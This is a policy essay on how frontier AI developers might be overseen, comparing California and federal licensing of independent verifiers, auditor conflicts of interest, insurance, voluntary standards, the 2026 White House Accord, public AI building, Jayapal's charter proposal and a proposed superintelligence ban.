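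Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, from 1 January 2029 only auditors registered with the state may audit the controls that AI systems need to comply with California law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the client company for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

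On 18 September, Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 moved the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The register is also due to open in 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on more ambitious steps, including placing IVO staff in frontier developers' offices, having IVOs verify developers' frameworks and risk assessments, and introducing a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

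California has therefore created the licensing part of a regulatory market, but the state sets no safety outcome for IVOs to achieve and does not require any firm to hire one. When the bills became law, their supporters said that industry could not be left to grade its own homework, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. A developer in California may still assess the safety of its own systems, subject to the reporting duties in SB 53.

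Connecticut kept more of the original bargain. Its spring 2026 AI law creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification will help a company in court but won't protect it completely. This account comes from *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also carries. The essay describes SB 813 as having failed, but the bill became law without its liability shield.

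### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal is closer to what Hadfield and Clark had in mind. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sponsor the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). They introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft, and Congress has not passed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two tiers of outside scrutiny. A large frontier developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the firm's practices are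 adequate. The IVO's review would also cover models that the firm uses only internally.

The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so that the developer could not withhold bad news. The developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to fix any problem, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether the fix is good enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the Under Secretary would receive the developer's account and the IVO's verdict on it.

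Most penalties in this part of the bill are for procedural failures. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, withholding records or misreporting, but the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting the IVO's advice. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise the bill relies on its emergency power. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and the developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the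 Secretary would have to justify the order.

That would improve considerably on the export-control letter that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June, because the Secretary would have to describe the danger in reasonable detail and state the conditions for lifting the order.

The outcome that IVOs must check is less satisfactory. The bill calls it "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and defines it as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model meets that standard, because one values faster drug discovery more than the other does. Hadfield and Clark wanted private regulators so that elected governments could keep such choices. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations narrow it, this definition would give much of the choice to a private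 body.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would reportedly override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers in November, so her version has better prospects in the new Congress than it would have had in July.

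### Who hires the checker

In most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay its verifier. AI Frontiers calls this the central flaw, because a verifier has a financial reason to go easy on the developers it depends on for income. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks selling mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Clark and Hadfield themselves cite this case as an example of how private regulation can go wrong.

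Better evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each factory picked and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a change to this arrangement over two years, in an experiment covering 473 plants. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

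About half the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and sent independent engineers to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year, the experimenters also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gases, but repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in the new system then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This fall was modest compared with the differences between plants, but it came mostly from the dirtiest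 ones.

This should worry anyone drafting an AI audit law. The usual safeguard, found in SB 813, the Illinois law and the audit clause in the FRONTIER Act, forbids a developer to make the auditor's fee depend on the findings. But an auditor who is paid in full for a damning report can still lose the client the next year. Random assignment removes that threat.

Still, the experiment changed several things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool or the repeat measurements. Honest reports also had consequences in Gujarat, because the regulator could close a plant. The engineers could settle a dispute by putting a probe in the chimney, but AI auditors have no such instrument, so an optimistic judgement would be much harder to expose than a false reading.

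Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so an auditor who lost one client could find another. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a handful of companies would count as very large frontier developers, and a verifier with four potential clients could lose a quarter of its market by offending one of them. That risk makes a Gujarat-style reform more valuable for AI, but random assignment would also be harder to run, since there may be only two or three qualified verifiers and some may have worked for a rival developer.

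A shared fund would be simpler. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independent non-profit fund that would select and pay assessors, so that no company could reward or punish its assessors and they would have no reason to please it. Legislators could add this to any of the existing schemes without changing what the verifiers examine. The companies would still supply money and might lobby over how much.

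The FRONTIER Act relies more on the licence. Fathom praises it for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate. The bill goes further by requiring regulations that make revocation mandatory when models an IVO has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer failed to act on it. This rule is well designed because it gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems in writing even if the client objects.

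Officials might hesitate to revoke a licence, because with only two or three licensed IVOs, losing one could leave several developers with nobody to assess them. Governments have been wary of losing another giant accounting firm since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, which cut the number of such firms from five to four. Threats to suspend an IVO from new work or cut its fee would be easier to carry out.

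### Rewarding a regulator for vigilance

Even a verifier that nobody is trying to influence may not work hard, since careful testing costs money and a clean report is easy to write. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han studied how a government should pay private regulators to prevent this. They used an evolutionary game, a mathematical model in which players copy the strategies that earn more. In the model, AI companies can behave safely or recklessly, and private regulators can invest in good detection or settle for poor detection.

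Bova, Di Stefano and Han found that paying regulators a bounty each time they catch a company behaving unsafely tends to be self-defeating, because companies learn how vigilant their regulator is and adjust. Suppose a careful regulator would catch nine in ten violations and a careless one would catch three in ten. Companies under the careful regulator behave safely, so it earns no bounties, even though it has paid for expensive tests. Companies under the careless regulator cut corners, and it collects three bounties for every ten violations. The careless regulator makes more money, so others copy it, and detection gets worse across the market.

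They recommend paying every regulator by default and withholding the money only when the government discovers that a regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. The careful regulator in the example then collects its full fee for supervising well-behaved companies. The careless one missed seven violations and loses its fee for each one the government discovers. A regulator therefore makes more money by detecting violations well, so long as the fee at risk is larger than the cost of the tests.

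This result comes from a simplified model, and real regulators also care about their reputations and the law. But a legislature could easily make the mistake it describes, since paying by results sounds sensible. The government would also have to return to doing some of the inspecting, because the scheme works only if officials sometimes repeat a private regulator's work and find what it missed, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to check an earlier finding, but a licensed IVO would carry them out. If the same IVO repeated its own work, the check would be worth very little.

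### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers would replace the hired verifier with an insurer. A developer would have to carry liability insurance to cover certain harms caused by its model. Before selling the policy, the insurer would examine the developer's precautions, charge more if they were poor, and perhaps refuse cover. Like the verifier, the insurer would be paid by the developer, but it would lose a lot of money if a favourable assessment proved wrong.

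The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would be in nearly the opposite position. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, unless someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A small testing firm could not survive a billion-dollar claim, and without immunity it might never enter the business. But with immunity, the main penalty a lazy verifier would face is the loss of its licence.

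Insurance has worked as private regulation elsewhere, for example where insurers inspected steam boilers before covering them. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the causes and set premiums accordingly. Insurers of AI lack that experience, and they may not know what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers cannot see which models their business customers run, what those models are used for, or whether the customers' claimed risk controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and it never developed the means of verification that insurers would have needed to make customers reduce their risks, in addition to pricing those risks.

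That evidence concerns companies that use AI, and a law could give insurers better access to the few companies that build frontier models. The size of the possible losses is a harder problem. An insurer whose policy covers up to $2 billion pays the same amount whether an attack causes $2 billion of damage or $200 billion, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between the two. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms better than the rare catastrophes for which legislators want IVOs. Insurance would also probably create more work for independent verifiers, because an insurer that cannot test a frontier model itself will want to hire somebody who can.

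### The staff the state would still need

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, worries that private regulators would weaken the state's capacity. Very few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and licensed IVOs funded by developers could outbid any ministry for them. Once an agency depends on private reports, legislators may see less reason to pay for public experts who could question those reports. After some years the government might be unable to take the work back, even if the private regulators were doing it badly.

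Defenders can answer that private organizations already have the expertise, and that waiting for governments to acquire it would leave developers unsupervised. This is a fair argument for using IVOs now, but it does not show that the state can do without its own experts. Every promising remedy for the conflict of interest requires officials to do something difficult, such as setting the fee, repeating some of the tests, or deciding whether a verifier that missed a problem was careless or unlucky.

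The FRONTIER Act would soon put that burden on the Under Secretary. The new office would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment. Before granting a licence, it would have to find that "every element" of the applicant's plan, including its benchmarks and methods, is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses are acceptably safe. An official who could make that finding with confidence could also judge a developer's safety framework directly.

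## The case for leaving most standards to firms, customers and courts

A licensing scheme needs officials who can tell a good safety test from a bad one. Some critics doubt that governments will ever have enough of them, and would leave most standards to developers, their customers and the courts.

The Cato Institute commentator who asked why anyone should trust a poor rower to steer made a version of this argument in response to Osborne and Gaebler's book in the 1990s. The commentator argued that the state was likely to steer badly because markets discover things that nobody knew beforehand, and a rule that rules out an option prevents people from learning by trying it. The commentator's example was American trucking. Economists correctly expected deregulation to lower freight rates, but they did not foresee that more flexible deliveries would let companies hold much smaller stocks of goods,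 which the commentator said saved tens of billions of dollars.

Trucking deregulation offers only limited support for leaving most standards to firms, customers and courts. In 1980 Congress gave hauliers more freedom over prices and routes, but it kept safety rules such as the limits on drivers' hours.

Dean Ball, whose opt-in scheme would shield certified developers from some lawsuits, applies the same reasoning to AI in Hyperdimensional's *On Private Governance*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate an AI system's safety or reliability, and that governments should generally not legislate for goals they cannot define. Democracies deliberately make it hard for officials to change rules quickly, because the state can seize property and imprison people. Private bodies lack those powers, so they can experiment more safely. Once they find what works, the state can write it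 into law or supervise the bodies that found it. Ball admits that trusting the industry this far is a risk, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight of the private bodies.

He compares today's AI policy to settlers on their way to Mars who argue about environmental permits before they have worked out how to get food and water. A reader commented on the essay that permits would become urgent if a settler planned to pour toxic chemicals into the water supply. This is a good reply, because experimenting with rules makes sense when people can survive and correct a mistake, but much less sense when the mistake could be a catastrophe.

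### Customers who can leave

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, is more concerned with accountability. In *The Case for Private AI Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, he objects to state AI laws that in practice bind the whole country. A woman in Ohio cannot vote out the California legislators whose rules govern her chatbot, and moving to Texas will not help her if the developer follows California's law everywhere. But she can cancel her subscription and switch to a competitor whose rules she prefers.

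Frazier thinks this also makes companies better laboratories than states. Even a small start-up may have more users than Wyoming has residents. A company can change a policy without a long public consultation, and it measures the results, whereas states often leave failed laws in force.

He adds an "admittedly large caveat" that the market must be strong, with firms of all sizes entering and leaving it and customers able to switch. Frontier AI only partly meets this condition. Customers can choose between several good chatbots, but training a frontier model costs so much that few newcomers will arrive with a different approach to safety. Customers also need to know what they are choosing between. They notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, but they seldom learn how well its developer protects the model from theft.

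Frazier concedes that some companies hide their experiments, and that a company may have reason to keep quiet about a safeguard that helps the public but hurts its business. He proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can sell a new product under lighter penalties if it shares more information with the government. That would help, though it relies on officials who can understand the information.

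Customers' ability to switch developers doesn't protect people who aren't customers. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients can't pressure the developer by taking their business elsewhere. The criminal is a customer, and will prefer the developer with the weakest safeguards. Frazier objects that California binds people who have no say in its laws, and the same objection applies to a developer that decides how much risk strangers should bear.

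Congress is also an obvious answer to his complaint about distant legislators, since the woman in Ohio helps to elect it. He worries about cost too, noting that the legal fees for something as small as updating a privacy policy can take about a tenth of a start-up's monthly budget. But this is a weak objection to the state laws on frontier AI, which reserve most of their duties for far larger companies.

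### Standards without statutes

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) makes the most careful version of the case. It defines a standard as a detailed specification that companies, engineers and often civil-society groups agree on in a standards body, and that anyone may adopt or ignore. Wi-Fi is one example. For AI, a standard might specify how to test a model's security, what its developer should disclose, or how outsiders should report a flaw. Mueller and Yoo argue that such standards would govern AI better than the regulation governments actually produce, even if imperfectly, and that it is a mistake to reject them for falling short of an ideal regulator that does not exist.

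Their best evidence concerns speed. European officials spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each system would have a particular use. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Within months of the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which reportedly matched advanced Western models with far less computing power. Mueller and Yoo argue that people who build these systems would see such changes coming sooner and could revise a standard faster. (California's legislators put the same number into SB 53 a year later, so either it was still useful or legislators learn as slowly as Mueller and Yoo suppose.)

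Standards can also apply across borders without a treaty, and a standards body can draw on experts whom governments cannot afford to hire. Mueller and Yoo cite private-sector salaries of up to $800,000 for people with new doctorates in AI.

They acknowledge the drawbacks. Large companies employ specialists who work only on standards, while a charity may struggle to send anyone to the meetings. If civil-society members made up only 15 per cent of a body's participants, the body could approve a standard that most of them opposed and still meet common definitions of consensus. Companies may also choose whichever body requires the least of them.

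Setting standards too early is also risky. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization, backed by many governments, designed a set of computer-network standards in advance. They proved too complicated and lost out to those of the internet's engineers, who wanted to see working software before they approved anything. If engineers write a safety standard before they know how to make a model safe, it could give people false confidence.

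This case is weakened most by the admission that adoption is voluntary and that some standards bring a company costs without any immediate benefit. A laptop maker that ignored Wi-Fi would have sold machines that could not connect to most wireless networks, but a developer that ignores a standard for biological-weapons testing has a product that works just as well and is ready sooner. Most of Mueller and Yoo's success stories involve getting machines to work together, where companies gain by conforming.

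*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, draws a similar distinction from history. It argues that private bodies coordinated the engineering of railways, securities markets and the internet well, but that each industry eventually needed more than private coordination. This reading of history supports a scheme in which both have a stake, since Hadfield co-wrote the regulatory markets proposal and Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes IVOs.

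Securities regulation supports their claim. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees both the exchanges and FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers. Internet governance is weaker support for the claim. Hadfield and Freedman write that ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet names, works under delegation from the US government, but the contract for this expired in 2016 and ICANN has continued without it.

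They name no public backing for the railways' standards, although the history would have helped their case. In 1883 the American railways adopted standard time zones by private agreement, because running trains on dozens of local times was a nuisance, and Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918. In the late 1880s the industry's car builders also agreed on a standard automatic coupler, so that workers would not have to stand between moving cars to join them. Many railways put off paying for the couplers, which, unlike the time zones, saved them no trouble, and in 1893 Congress made automatic couplers compulsory.

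### Reputation, contract, insurance and liability

A developer that ignores a voluntary standard pays no fine, so supporters of private governance need somebody else to make carelessness expensive.

The public can put pressure on a company by turning against it. Mueller and Yoo imagine that industry moves to a lenient standards body while academics and civil-society groups stay behind and write a stricter standard. Companies that chose the lenient standard would risk a backlash and perhaps new regulation, which gives well-known firms a reason to at least appear responsible. But the public has to notice the difference between two long technical documents, and it usually notices only after something has gone wrong.

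Large customers can set standards through contracts. A bank that buys access to a model can demand outside testing, prompt notice of any incident, and compensation if the model leaks client data. If the developer breaks these terms, the bank can sue or stop paying without involving a regulator. Governments can do the same with the AI they buy. But customers bargain for themselves. The bank will push hard to protect its clients' data, yet it has little reason to pay more to make strangers safer from a biological attack.

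Insurers can also reward precautions with lower premiums, and a firm may want cover even if no law requires it. But Hadfield and Freedman point out that insurers cannot price the risk until they know who will have to pay when an AI system does harm. Only legislatures and courts can settle that.

Tort liability does the most to fill the gaps, because an injured person can sue a developer without having been its customer. Plaintiffs have already sued over chatbots that they say contributed to self-harm. In negligence cases, American courts ask whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution it skipped, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss.

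Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on extra tests that would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, five times the cost of the tests, so a developer that skipped them would be negligent. If it expects to pay for the whole disaster, it will run the tests without any official telling it to. Voluntary standards also help. Mueller and Yoo note that a court may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof.

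Courts act after the damage, but as the example shows, the prospect of a judgment can change what a company does beforehand. This deterrent weakens when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. If the developer in the example is worth only $1 billion, it can lose no more than that. A 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion costs it $10 million on average, so skipping $20 million of tests becomes profitable. Even the richest developers, which could pay for a $10 billion disaster, could not pay for a pandemic.

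Mueller and Yoo also count a credible threat of government regulation among the strongest reasons for firms to adopt demanding standards.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the fullest current example of this approach. Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

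Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of its own board. The committee receives the reports and must see that the company fixes any problems, so the highest level of formal oversight is inside the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that legislators or regulators will adopt them later.

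Ball recommends roughly this sequence, in which industry finds out what works and the state then decides what to do with it. Mueller and Yoo want more than this, because they would have academics and civil-society groups help write the standards.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. When he announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, nothing the government had released gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has cited finance as a precedent because regulators there worked out risk models with the industry, but those regulators could also compel banks to act.

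One member of the task force, Andrew Ferguson, has some relevant power as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that deceive the public. The commission could probably act against a signatory that falsely claimed an outside auditor was checking its models. But a company that hired an undemanding auditor and described the arrangement truthfully would run little risk of such action.

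The threat of regulation was also weak when the companies signed. El Cronista reported in October that Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, though some industry leaders were asking for it. Even if the new Congress passes a law, Trump could veto it.

On 3 December the task force met the signatories and the White House announced deadlines, which are listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for introducing controls that keep models out of computer systems they should not access. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have their board committees meet.

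The first deadline is at the end of December, so it is too early to judge whether the companies will keep to the timetable. Outsiders will at least be able to check whether they meet the dates. But the commitments that CNA lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings, so a customer or an insurer comparing two signatories could confirm that both had hired an auditor without learning which had the more dangerous problems.

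## The case that standards are not enough: public building, charters and bans

Binding rules, licensed verifiers and voluntary standards all let private firms build frontier AI. Some critics think no set of standards will hold for long if private firms do the building. Some of them want the state to build AI systems itself, or to own part of the companies that do. Others would let private firms build only under a public charter, or would ban the most powerful systems.

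### Does steering require rowing?

Osborne and Gaebler feared that officials who spend all day running a service would neglect its goals, but officials may also lose the ability to judge a service if they never run one. Greer, Wismar and colleagues, in *Steer don’t row?*, a brief for the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, conclude that "to steer is often to row".

Their argument is largely about information. They warn that elaborate splits between policy and management, and complicated public-private partnerships, can keep a government from learning what it needs to know, and that simpler arrangements can work better. A health ministry that runs its own hospitals can hear about a failing ward from the people who work there. If it buys care under contract, it may hear only what the contract requires the hospital to report. The FRONTIER Act would create a long reporting chain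 of this kind, in which a developer's engineers explain a problem to a verifier, who explains it to an Under Secretary, who may have to explain it to the Secretary of Commerce.

Applied to frontier AI, the argument has three premises:

1. To set a sensible limit and notice when a firm breaks it, officials need detailed knowledge of how engineers build these systems and how the systems fail.
2. People gain much of that knowledge by doing the work, and lose it when they stop.
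3. A government that does not build cannot get enough of this knowledge in other ways, such as testing private models, hiring from industry or demanding reports.

If all three claims are true, a government that wants to steer must do some of the building. Few people would dispute that officials need the knowledge. The other two claims, that it comes mainly from doing the work and that a government can't get it any other way, need to be tested against evidence. The last matters most, because officials who can learn enough by testing private models don't need to train their own.

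Britain's railways show how quickly an organisation can lose knowledge of the work it contracts out. After privatisation in the 1990s, Railtrack, the company that owned the track, left maintenance to contractors. In October 2000 a cracked rail broke under a train at Hatfield and four people died. Railtrack did not know how many other rails were in the same condition, so it imposed speed limits at hundreds of places and disrupted services for months. Its successor, Network Rail, took maintenance back in-house by the end of 2004. Peters (2003), in *The Capacity to Govern*, argues that the public went on holding the government responsible for the trains, so ministers kept the responsibility but had weakened the controls they once used to meet it.

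Political scientists call a government in this condition a hollow state. R. A. W. Rhodes argued in 1994 that contracting out and semi-independent agencies had split British government into so many pieces that ministers risked losing control. In *In search of the hollow crown*, Saward (1997) examined the evidence that central government had lost capacity in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada. He found no strong evidence of this in privatisation. Britain had privatised most, but its ministers had driven the sales from the centre, which looks more like strength than decay. Saward also cited Giandomenico Majone, who thought that privatisation tends to strengthen a state's capacity to regulate.

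Saward's finding counts against the broad version of the hollow-state thesis, but he was mainly asking whether central government could still enforce its decisions. A government can have that power without knowing how to use it well. The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market within days, but Amazon's researchers had found the flaw and Anthropic built most of the fix.

Aircraft and medicines are stronger counterexamples, because their regulators employ specialists who judge products that the state does not make. Greer and his colleagues were therefore right to qualify their claim with "often". The idea of a state that has forgotten how to row also fits AI poorly, because no government ever knew how to train a frontier model. Government testing bodies may be able to learn enough without training one. People who doubt this have proposed that the state do more of the work itself.

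### From public computers to a public takeover

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and the former White House official Alex Pascal, makes a detailed American case for public building. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that a government which relies on a few companies for AI in defence and public services may become locked into their products and prices. They want the government to own computing capacity, develop some models with its own staff, and regulate private AI companies more like utilities. Private firms would still build systems, but the government would have an alternative. The proposal directly addresses the weakness that critics of Osborne and Gaebler saw in Pentagon contracting. A public team could also tell the government when a contractor's claims were implausible.

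The least ambitious step is to provide public computers. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers computing power and data at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. That averages $1.3 billion over three years, about an eighth of what the smallest "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act would spend in that time. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft contributed some of the resources for a pilot that opened in 2024. Public computers help academics check developers' claims, but providing them does not teach officials how to train a model.

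Switzerland went further and built a model. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods are open to inspection. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer that cost roughly 100 million Swiss francs and also serves many other projects.

The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and it learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token:

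6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about one-sixteenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶, and it also falls short of the EU's 10²⁵.

Apertus shows that public institutions can train a competent model and explain how they did it. Its engineers learned things about data and training failures that they could not have learned from reading a safety framework. But the abilities that most worry lawmakers have appeared in much larger systems, and a team that has never trained such a system can teach regulators less about those abilities.

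An international laboratory might close that gap. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have funded jointly since 1954. The think tank estimates the cost at about €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, much of it for computing. That is more than three times the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a very large developer, so the laboratory could at least attempt frontier work, though the richest private firms may still outspend it.

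CERN's members share discoveries in particle physics that none of them could sell. A frontier model has commercial and military value, so the members of a joint AI laboratory would have to agree on who may use it, where to put the computers and whether to publish results that could help an attacker. Governments might take years to negotiate this. The laboratory would also need many of the engineers private developers are competing to hire.

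Part ownership would avoid the need to build a rival. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies would pay in shares, creating a fund that Sanders values at almost $7 trillion. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and approved by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public. A 5 per cent annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

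The government would not have to raise $7 trillion, but existing shareholders would lose half their holdings and would probably sue. Unlike a research laboratory, the fund would own part of the private companies building frontier AI. But shareholder votes are a clumsy way to supervise a safety test, and ministers in New Zealand found that they did not control even the departments they owned outright.

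The payments also create a conflict of interest. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*, commissioners would have to give up their own financial interests in the companies. But the fund would still hold trillions of dollars in AI stock, and delaying a dangerous model could reduce both the fund's value and everyone's annual payment.

A full takeover has an American precedent in atomic energy. The wartime Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. In 1946 Congress put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the programme and gave the government ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Private companies could not own reactors until Congress changed the law in 1954. Even under this monopoly, contractors did much of the rowing. General Electric ran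 the plutonium works at Hanford, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

The US government had funded the atomic industry from the start, so in 1946 it had no private owners to buy out. If it took over frontier AI companies, the Constitution would require it to pay their owners fair compensation, and AP gives a recent valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic alone. Much of that value depends on employees, who could resign the day after a takeover. The government would get full-scale frontier systems, but it might have to hire the previous owners' managers to run them.

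### Building only with a charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal would leave AI companies in private ownership but set conditions on their permission to operate. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes a system in which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. A company that refused the charter's terms, broke them or endangered the public would have to shut down.

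The details are in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress itself would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years. The main conditions are:

- **Testing and release:** A developer would have to demonstrate the safety of a high-risk system in an isolated government facility and obtain federal approval before releasing it. Officials and certified non-profits could go on testing systems in use.
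- **Shutdown:** Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown mechanism that federal inspectors could order them to use.
- **Management:** Boards would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.
- **Ownership:** A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. Chartered companies could not run search or social media services, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking.
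- **Data and workers:** Companies could not use copyrighted works or personal likenesses without permission and payment. They would have to bargain with unions and could not compel employees to train their own replacements.

Charter fees would pay for the authority, and a separate tax on certain uses of data would help fund payments to the public. States could adopt stricter rules.

The framework would create the power to refuse a dangerous model before release, which no current American law on frontier AI provides. Its penalties would also be much heavier than the fines in the state laws, because a company that lost its charter would lose its whole American business. Jayapal's office says the terms would add to existing federal, state and local laws without replacing them.

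Jayapal's comparison with banks is only partly apt, because an agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, grants national bank charters today. Asking Congress to approve individual companies is closer to an older practice. In 1816 Congress gave the Second Bank of the United States a 20-year charter, and the fight over its renewal became an issue in the 1832 presidential election. A developer awaiting renewal would have good reason to court members of Congress, who could demand favours unrelated to safety.

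The framework also leaves "AI company" undefined. A narrow definition might cover only businesses that train models, while a broad one could cover a hospital that adapts a model to read scans. Google would presumably have to split up under either definition, because it trains frontier models and also makes chips and runs a cloud service and a search engine.

A bill would have to answer these questions, and Jayapal has not introduced one. She released the framework on 1 October 2026, and Broadband Breakfast still described it as a legislative framework on 28 November, so it has no legal force and no text for Congress to vote on.

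### Banning superintelligence

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

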